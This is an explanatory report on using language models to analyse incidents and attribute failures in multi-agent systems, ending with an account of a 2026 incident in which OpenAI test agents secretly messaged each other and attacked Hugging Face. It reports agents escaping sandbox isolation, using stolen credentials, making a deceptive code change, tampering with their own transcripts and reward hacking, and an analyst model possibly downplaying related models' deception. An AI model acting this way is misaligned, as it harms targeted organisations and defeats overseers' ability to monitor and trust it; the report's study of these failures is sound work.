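Hochstein compares model-written reports with reports by people who worked hard to understand the incident. Many human reports fall short of that standard. *Experience feedback committees* studied hospital departments where staff committees analysed incidents. The committees searched all seven areas of hidden causes that their method required in only 21 of 91 reports (23%). They explored organisational factors most often, in 70% of the analyses, so they did at least look beyond individual mistakes.

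Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) explains that companies also leave things out of public reports because they write them mainly for customers, journalists and other outsiders. They aim to give just enough detail to convince these readers that they understand the incident. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) briefly reviewed 584 published reports and found that most covered the cause and the repair but not how engineers had detected and investigated the problem.

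Incident reports may even omit the cause. Tran and colleagues found that many of the reports they collected from cloud companies contained little more than a notice that the problem was over. They warn that the other reports reflect what engineers chose to disclose and may not include every causal factor. A model trained on these reports, or graded against them, may learn to leave out the same things. The problem extends to models that classify public reports of AI incidents.

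Models can sometimes add causes that people missed. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models the narratives of 19 published radiotherapy incidents, without the expert analysis, and asked for root causes and contributing factors. On average, 70% of the causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed matched the published analysis, but medical physicists judged 92% to be correct. About a fifth of its causes were therefore reasonable but missing from the published analysis. The physicists had only written accounts, so they could not confirm that each cause had contributed to the incident.

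The physicists also found fabricated or inaccurate details in 11% of the analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% of those by OpenAI's o3, although most were minor. One case was a routine alert with no harm and no workflow failure. Three models explained a failure that had not happened, and the fourth declined to produce a root cause analysis. Under the study's scoring rules, it failed on every measure, even though Wang and colleagues agreed with its interpretation.

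The wording of the prompt affected the analysis here too. Given a one-sentence request for a root cause analysis of a sample case, the model identified broad systemic failures. A longer prompt, based on professional guidance, included instructions to give a sequence of events and repeatedly ask "why". With that prompt, the model identified more specific problems, such as a gap in training about movement of the small bowel, and separated root causes from the conditions that had enabled them.

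The case for AI is strongest when there are more reports than anyone could read. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes how Arteaga and Park used language models to analyze written accounts of road crashes. The accounts mentioned factors, such as alcohol, that officials had often missed or miscoded in the form's standard fields.

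Much of Hochstein's objection also does not apply to Zalando's pipeline, because it analyzed old postmortems, and engineers had already thought through the incidents when they wrote them. If models start to write the postmortems, a later model will look for patterns in text that no engineer had to think through. An invented cause that appears in many reports could then look like a trend.

Even an AI system that reads incident reports perfectly can find only what people have reported. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to sort 400 incident reports from a British maternity service into ten topics. Problems with documentation appeared in 29% of the reports, and problems with communication and with patient transfers in 26% each. The researchers then interviewed 14 clinicians, who described obstacles to reporting such as complicated forms, little feedback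 and doubts about whether it was safe to speak up. The interviews showed that staff under-reported near misses and the conduct of colleagues, so a hospital that set its priorities by counting topics in the reports would underestimate both.

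## Tracing an AI team's failure to one agent and one step

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task, often under an orchestrator that plans the work and instructs the others. These systems often fail by returning a wrong answer, without crashing. Software can record every message the agents exchange. In automated failure attribution, another language model, the judge, reads this transcript and names the agent and the step to blame.

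*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which tracing the failure to one agent and one step works well. A team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in that table, and counted the film just below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five, but the right answer was six. A developer who is sent to step 16 can find the mistake at once, without searching the whole log.

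### The earliest error that would have saved the run

Much of the research on this task builds on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from a team that people designed. Several annotators read the logs and settled on one agent and one step as the source of each failure.

They were looking for the decisive error. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ[t] be the run that would follow if the agent's wrong action at step t were replaced with a correct one and the team carried on from there. Then:

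C(τ) = {t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[t]) = 0}

t* = min C(τ)

C(τ) is the set of steps whose correction would turn failure into success. This is the counterfactual test. The decisive error t* is the earliest step in C(τ). Choosing the earliest is a stopping rule of the kind Rasmussen described, and it matters whenever more than one step passes the test.

Suppose a team of AI agents pays an invoice. At step 3, the reading agent misreads £1,200 as £12,000. At step 7, the checking agent approves the payment without comparing it with the order, and the team overpays. Correcting either step would have prevented the overpayment, because the team would have either read the right amount at step 3 or caught the mistake at step 7. Both errors were necessary, but the annotator records only step 3.

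In a second invented run, a team fills in a table of populations, and the run fails if any figure is wrong. One agent copies a wrong figure for Norway at step 4, and another does the same for Sweden at step 6. A third agent assembles the table and makes no mistake of its own. Correcting only one of the two figures leaves the other wrong, so the run still fails.

| | Invoice: both errors needed | Table: either error enough |
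|---|---|---|
| Correct only the first error | Succeeds | Fails |
| Correct only the second error | Succeeds | Fails |
| Correct both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| C(τ) | {3, 7} | Empty |
| Decisive error | Step 3 | None |

For the second run the set is empty and has no earliest member, so by this definition the run has no decisive error, even though two agents plainly made mistakes. An annotator who must name a step for every run still has to pick one of the two mistakes.

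A run may also contain no faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges when many individually reasonable actions interact. It concludes that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

### How well judges find the labelled step

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a judge find the error: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found an error, or running a binary search by repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

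Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with newer models and added their own system, DeFA. These are their results with GLM-5.2, as percentages of the 184 runs:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 |

DeFA was the most accurate of the eight methods compared, both at identifying the agent and at identifying the exact step. It first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious events, traces where each error came from and what later agents did with it, and chooses one step. In the invoice run, such a map could contain both the misreading and the skipped check, but the benchmark gives credit for only one of them.

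The low exact scores are partly due to how researchers posed the question. When a judge read the whole log at once, its answer was within one step of the labeled step far more often than it was exactly right. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that numbering the steps and giving the judge the annotators' guidance again raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-designed team's runs from 6% to 24%.

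Simple methods can sometimes match an AI judge. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the hand-designed team's runs, it found the labelled step 17.2% of the time, the same as a GPT-4o judge, compared with 4.2% expected by chance. On the other runs, GPT-4o found the step 30.2% of the time and the program 12.7%.

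### When the annotators disagree

Some of the labels are doubtful. Zhang's annotators said they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases, and they initially disagreed on about 20%. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, so the published labels don't show them.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In one run, the team tried to find a page first by scrolling and then by using a calendar. In the second attempt, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. Instead of reporting this, the agent clicked an unrelated control. The orchestrator and the agent both made mistakes, and either could have prevented the wrong click.

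In seven of the 14 runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The uncertain cases may also be harder, and the samples are small. Still, a judge whose answer differs from a doubtful label may have analysed the run correctly.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently reviewed 289 failed runs and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. They had no instructions about what counted as a good strategy, which probably increased the disagreement. One engineer might expect the team to start with a web search, for example, while another would accept writing code first.

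These disagreements do not establish that failures usually have several causes. Two engineers can mark different steps because they prefer different strategies, even if a single change at either step would have saved the run. Annotators can also agree that several steps were to blame. Ranking steps by how many annotators marked them, as In and colleagues do, preserves more information than a single label but does not show which errors had to occur together for the run to fail.

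The three annotators' low agreement may also be partly due to the question they were asked, which was to identify one decisive step. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports very high agreement, a kappa of 0.929, when people answered a narrower question by sorting failures on a software benchmark into defined categories.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at attribution because they wrongly assumed a single right answer. Their scores partly support this. The measure they used gives a judge a higher score, up to 1, for ranking first the steps that most annotators marked. On the hand-designed team's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. But DeFA reached 52.7% against the old single labels, so better methods also account for some of the progress.

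### Recording more than one failure

One alternative is to record every type of failure in a run. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, has 14 types in three groups: problems with system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. Researchers at Berkeley derived it from more than 1,600 transcripts of seven agent frameworks.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), working with IBM, applied the MAST failure taxonomy to agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. Runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure types, and runs by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3, often because one early mistake set off others. Verification failures, such as declaring success without evidence, were nearly universal. The researchers recommend that an agent obtain outside proof, such as a cleared alert, before it closes a ticket.

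A decisive-error label easily misses a failed check, because the check usually comes after the mistake it should have caught. A MAST analysis of the invoice run could record both the mistake and the failed check. However, a failure type recorded in a run did not necessarily cause the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues separate fatal types from harmless ones, such as messy behaviour in a run that can still succeed.

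Other researchers allow several answers for similar reasons. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) permits several labels per run because causes can interact. *POIROT* (2026) tests judges on simulated teams in which more than one component can be at fault, and requires them to name every component at fault and no others. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for every step whose correction makes the run succeed. This method would find both errors in the invoice run but neither in the population table.

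Du and Chen (2026), in *AUDITA*, can represent both runs because they grade responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and W is any set of other conditions that the analyst must hold fixed for that change to work. In the invoice run, changing either action is enough, so each agent scores 1. In the population table, both actions must change, so each agent scores ½. The scores measure how closely the outcome depended on an agent's action and don't have to add up to 1.

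Du and Chen rerun each failure to check the causes they report, and they also ask whether an agent neglected a duty. They tested this on a team that solved arithmetic problems, in which several solvers proposed answers and an aggregator combined them. In 138 of 145 failures, the joint cause was a solver's mistake and the aggregator's neglect of its duty. That figure depends heavily on the duty the researchers assigned. In another test, changing the standard of duty changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases, even though the causal facts were the same.

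They also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled as the agent responsible. Failures like the invoice run may therefore be common in the benchmark. But Du and Chen identified these agents by their roles, so the figure does not show how often speaking up would have prevented the failure.

Experiments with simulated robot accidents help separate the judge's errors from those caused by the question. When nobody was at fault, language-model judges still named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, so that error was the judges' own. In other cases, a worker was struck during maintenance because nobody had issued a required halt order. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the party that should have issued the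 order, so this error came largely from the list. The experiments used older open models, mainly Qwen2.5-72B, and current judges may do better in both kinds of case.

When a benchmark lets a judge name several agents, the judge can get credit by blaming all of them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

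### Training and repairing agents with one label

Single labels are practical because a program can score them without interpreting an explanation, and they give a developer one place to start. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, still labels each failure with one agent and one step. Deng and colleagues also fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions. The agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual procedure. However, each diagnosis included an explanation as well as a step, and they did not compare these diagnoses with ones that named several errors.

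Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to *Who&When*, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built the dataset by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The inserted error was therefore necessary for the failure, which gives the label a firm causal basis. But the rest of the team may still have been at fault. If someone inserts the misread invoice and the checker lets it through, the label is the same as if the team had no checker. Like the cloud benchmarks with one injected fault, this design produces few failures that needed two independent mistakes.

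DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 Who&When Pro runs, but it identified the type of error in only 41.0%. A developer would usually know where to look but would often be given the wrong explanation of the error.

Inserted errors can also leave traces that natural ones do not. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao could find the labelled step 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content. Judges trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points.

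Even accurate labels can mislead when a company adds them up. In an invented example, ten agents each make a mistake in ten different runs, and the same checker misses all 100 mistakes:

| | Decisive errors on record | Failures that a repair could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten agents | 10 | 10 |
| The checker | 0 | 100 |

The checker acts last, so its error is never the earliest. A team that retrained only the labelled agents would make ten separate repairs and leave the checker unchanged. A model trained as a checker on these labels would not learn from them that approving a wrong answer is a mistake.

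Testing a repair helps guard against blaming the wrong step, but it can still leave out other causes. Ma and colleagues' DoVer system edits a suspected step, usually by changing an instruction or a plan, and reruns the team from there. It rescued 18% to 28% of failed attempts on two sets of general-assistant tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. Often several different edits could each rescue the same run, which is a reason not to call the first successful edit the cause. Agents also behave differently from one rerun to the next, so a correction may only make the failure less likely.

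The opposite problem occurs with the population table. If the team still fails after a faithful correction, DoVer counts the suspicion as refuted. Correcting only Norway's figure, or only Sweden's, would therefore clear the agent that got it wrong. DoVer also measures partial progress, which could show that one figure had improved. But a developer would have to correct both figures in the same rerun to confirm that the two errors together explained the failure, and ten suspicious steps make 45 possible pairs to test.

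## AI agents analysing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages without permission, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and most of the attackers seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

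A judge in Who&When reads the log of one team and names one step, whereas the investigators of this attack had more than a thousand transcripts from agents that nobody had organised as a team. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they had to rely on AI analysts.

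### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

At the end of July, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then had about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. With the fuller set, they also corrected a misunderstanding of their own. They had thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project.

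Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team gave most of the reading to AI analysts built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of sub-agents. The main method was to search the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The model went through every transcript in pieces, listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report of its conclusions with the best examples. People then read the report and checked some of the excerpts.

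The team ran twelve such sweeps over the full set. As in Zalando's pipeline, each stage could discard something that the next one needed, and here the tightest limit was how much the researchers could read. They had little time to read the results of three sweeps, including the only two about how the agents had worked together.

### Errors in more than a thousand pages

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which Wijk and colleagues could only spot-check, but they still found a variety of errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The write-ups were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings, a serious fault when people have time to read only the highlights. An analyst that was free to look for anything interesting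 found real conflicts between agents, but it also made many claims that did not hold up when checked. In one anecdote, agents pressed another agent to sacrifice its own task for the group, but the analyst did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the agent did so.

An early sweep for deception missed that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. The researchers discovered this in follow-up work and added a sweep specifically for tampering, which led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests. Asking specifically about tampering clearly helped, but the new sweep still missed several cases the researchers already knew about.

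A failed search can also be mistaken for missing evidence. When the team had only the early transcripts, it had an analyst search them for the writer of each message in a sample. The analyst found the writers of three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. Anyone who trusted the first count would have thought the transcripts were even less complete than they were.

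The analysts did much better at some tasks with definite answers. In the fuller set, an analyst traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them, and matched six more to a likely author. Analysts also helped to estimate when each action had happened, using the moments when an agent had seen a clock. The team tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. No such test exists for whether an analyst has picked the most important event in a transcript.

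Spot-checks are a weak substitute. Suppose that the thousand pages contain 10,000 claims and that 1% of them are seriously wrong (both figures are invented). The chance that a person who checks 50 random claims finds no serious error is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

That person would probably be reassured, even though about 100 serious errors remained in the pages. Checking claims also doesn't reveal events that an analyst left out. The researchers read some random stretches of transcript, but an analyst had selected most of the passages they read.

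### A deceptive act and two lenient readings

During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, describing it as temporary diagnostic work. The AI analyst that wrote up this episode did not clearly say that the act was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call its analysis "substantially misleading".

They asked another analyst to review the behaviour, but it did not supply the missing judgement. It said that its colleague may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as the agent knew, perhaps from the repository's owner too.

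The board consisted of other agents engaged in the same unauthorised activity, so its approval did not authorise anything. The stolen credentials and false description are evidence against the owner's supposed approval. A researcher who accepted the review as a correction, or took a position midway between the two analysts, would have ended up further from the truth than after reading the original write-up. The reviewer ran on the same model as the original analyst, so it probably shared that analyst's weakness, much as the analysts of Volvo's trucks could share an error.

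The researchers did not see either analyst plainly lie, and they had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. The analysts erred in judgement and emphasis. A program that required a source for every sentence would not have caught this, because a summary can leave out the word "deceptive" without containing a false statement.

A lenient explanation can be correct. In another transcript, an agent reasoned that a different method would look less suspicious, and an analyst explained that the agent was worried about an automated filter, not a person. This may well be right, because the sweeps found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks and only rarely about evading people.

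But that finding came from the same analysts, so it is one of the report's conclusions most likely to be skewed if they were lenient. It has some outside support, since OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression and the company's monitoring for severe deception had detected nothing notable by then.

### A model investigating its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol was both the analyst and one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the analyst model and the computing time.

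Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the AI agents analysing the attack had lied to them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading hundreds of transcripts of such cooperation might have encouraged it to cooperate in this way again. The researchers noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

METR had reason to be wary, because it had evaluated the same model in June and found that one of its main measurements depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more often than any other publicly tested model and then tried to cover its tracks. The estimated length of software task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted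 the cheating.

A model that cheats to pass a test will not necessarily lie in a report that isn't scored. Several of the documented errors also look like unreliability, since leaving data out of a figure or inventing differences between datasets does not obviously help the accused agents. The lenient summaries are harder to explain that way, and either a dishonest or a careless analyst might bury important findings under a thousand pages.

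At least three explanations fit the leniency. GPT-5.6 Sol may adopt the viewpoint of whatever transcript it reads. It may share an outlook with related models, so that their choices seem reasonable to it. Or it may protect them deliberately. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving it transcripts of equally serious misconduct in different forms:

| Explanation | Agents from another company | OpenAI agents, written reasoning removed | OpenAI agents, labelled as another company's |
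|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the viewpoint of the transcript | Still lenient | Less lenient | Still lenient |
| Shares an outlook with related models | Less lenient | Still lenient | Still lenient |
| Protects related models deliberately | Less lenient | Still lenient | Less lenient |

The false labels would work only if the model did not recognise its relatives by their style.

Hugging Face's own investigation avoided the direct conflict, but not deliberately, since the company did not yet know whose model had attacked it. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then ran AI agents on its own machines using GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that anyone can download. The agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuilt the timeline in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually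 take days.

Those analysts read a log of actions, which probably contained much less self-justification for them to adopt than transcripts of the agents' reasoning would have, but also less evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face does not report how accurate the analysts were, so the case shows that using another developer's model is practical but not that it is more reliable. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar safeguards, and OpenAI had to switch them off before GPT-5.6 Sol could do the work. An outside investigator who relies on a commercial model may therefore need its developer's cooperation even when that developer is not under investigation.

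### Seven motives or one

The AI analysts tended to produce too much detail. One sorted the agents' activity into 56 subcategories, which Wijk and colleagues found "flawed but detailed" and had to merge into a few broad groups. None of the errors these researchers report is an oversimplified causal explanation, whereas Palcuie found that Claude at Anthropic was too quick to settle on one cause.

The best evidence on single causes comes from an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. Analysts tagged every motive that each agent had expressed:

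| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or almost four motives per agent. An analyst also picked one primary motive for each agent. About 60% then appeared to be after the scorer and about 30% after solutions or transcripts. The two leading motives must have overlapped a great deal, because the number of agents with both is at least:

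97 + 89 − 100 = 86

Someone who saw only the primary motives might think the agents formed two groups with different aims, although at least 86 of the 100 had expressed both. The model could describe several motives when the question allowed it, and the apparent division came from asking for only one motive.

The longer list may include hopes that had no effect, because an agent that writes at length will mention many in passing, and an analyst can tag all of them without knowing which ones mattered. The researchers had no time to inspect the tags carefully. They also could not run the counterfactual test, such as checking whether agents would still have joined after learning that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers.

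The lack of single-cause errors is only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't tend to make them. Most sweeps asked whether a behaviour had occurred, not why, so the analysts had few opportunities to name a cause. Tidy but wrong explanations are also harder to notice than a figure with data missing, so the list of known errors may leave some out.

The agents under investigation had also been diagnosing failures. Their workspaces sometimes crashed and restarted, and an early theory on the message board was that memory errors were the cause. This single-cause explanation lost support when other agents reported restarts without heavy memory use, and the agents set out to gather more data. Later, one agent predicted a large wave of restarts from the interval between just two earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave did not arrive on time.

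### How a borrowed viewpoint narrows an explanation

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Taking that perspective is partly useful, because an investigator who reconstructs how things looked at the time is less likely to repeat the mistake of Fischhoff's students, who could not set aside an outcome they knew. When investigating Bhopal, it helps to know that the worker thought inserting the safety disc was the maintenance department's job, but this does not make the missing disc unimportant, and the investigation still has to look beyond what the worker knew.

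When other agents began to post soon after the main message board was started, the agent that had started it apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It did not fully see that its own first message had inspired them. An analyst that accepted this explanation would have reported a coincidence and missed a cause of the posts. Wijk and colleagues found the connection by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

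An analyst can also mistake an agent's false beliefs for facts. Agents altered records because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. An analyst that repeated the agents' reasoning would therefore blame a strict scorer instead of the agents' mistaken belief that there was one.

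An analyst who adopts an agent's viewpoint can therefore find many causes and still give a narrow explanation. All seven motives in the table are things an agent wanted or had been told to do. Leveson would also ask about the engineers who set up the test and the managers above them, and an agent's reasoning is not a good source on either group. The analysts were only partly responsible for this limit, because the terms of the inquiry excluded safeguards and training.

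The bias may not always make the agents look innocent. The agents wrote excitedly about their breakthroughs and often described themselves as a well-organised collective. The researchers worry that analysts who took this at face value exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents had been, which would make the attack look more like the work of a single organised group.

### What people could have done with more time

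Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written far more useful reports. Better prompts helped only somewhat. They found that AI agents were often unreliable and showed poor judgement in this kind of work, as METR had found in earlier research (Frontier Risk Report, May 2026). They are therefore less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

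They also say that a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A rough calculation supports them. Assume that each transcript has a million tokens, which is probably too low, that a token is three quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

- one transcript: 750,000 words ÷ 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours
- all 1,300 transcripts: 65,000 hours, or nearly 11 years for three people working full time

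The analysts could in principle have read the same text once in under four minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the most OpenAI allowed the team.

More time would have helped most if people had spent it on a few important transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. On the same assumptions, three people could read those eleven transcripts in full in four to five weeks. They could then judge the agents' conduct for themselves, but would still depend on GPT-5.6 Sol having picked the right eleven.

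## Competing causal accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

The transcripts record what the agents were trying to do, but not why so many agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could work together, or why nobody at the company stopped them. OpenAI published its explanation in a technical report and a blog post on 26 August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. By then journalists and state officials had offered shorter explanations, and in November California argued one of them in court.

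### OpenAI's account

In the technical report, OpenAI traces the attack to training runs in May. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and downloaded software from an internal package server. On 8 May, one of them had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board.

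OpenAI's staff then had several chances to notice the problem:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
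- **5 July:** Heavy use by agents had crashed the server. Responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it, closed the known holes and rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
- **7 July:** The evaluations restarted. Agents were back on the internet early the next day, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

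OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the hidden original and received a high reward. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

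The technical report attributes the agents' misbehaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In the blog post, OpenAI adds two failures of its own, the missing safeguards and the weak response to early warnings. As an example of how messages changed behaviour, it describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

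The evaluation ran without many of the protections in customers' versions because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The company later tested some of those protections and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is close to a counterfactual test, but it measures how individual agents behave and doesn't show whether the whole attack would have happened.

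Even a hundredfold drop may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that 35,000 agents are running and each has a 2% chance of attempting a break-in, which gives about 700 attackers. After a hundredfold drop, each has a 0.02% chance, and about seven still try. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)³⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The figures 35,000 and 2% are invented. Seven agents working separately would be much less dangerous than 700 sharing their discoveries, so the benefit of the safeguard depends partly on whether the agents can communicate.

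### The conditions that METR identified

Wijk and colleagues put more weight on how the evaluation was set up. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many turned to the package server. All the agents shared this server, so they could see traces of one another's downloads even before they began to communicate. Many ran at the same time, and some had budgets large enough to continue for days, which made long joint projects possible.

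OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, at least that many should have gone unsolved. One likely explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an agent had the right answer, not whether it had used the specified weakness, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by finding the answer another way. The estimate of 30% to 40% may also be too high.

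The unsolved tasks clearly mattered, because they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved one was this many times as likely to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

But the other 7% were tasks that models had solved before, so impossible tasks are not the whole explanation. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more capacity to reason.

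The two accounts together give at least seven contributing factors:

| Contributing factor | Who could have changed it | Did METR's terms cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating and probing | OpenAI | No |
| Many tasks were impossible | ExploitGym's authors and OpenAI | Yes |
| Many agents ran at once, some with very large budgets | OpenAI | Yes |
| Agents shared a package server with security flaws | OpenAI and the server software's developer | Partly |
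| The evaluation lacked the usual safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI | No |
| Staff saw warnings but did not stop the activity | OpenAI | No |
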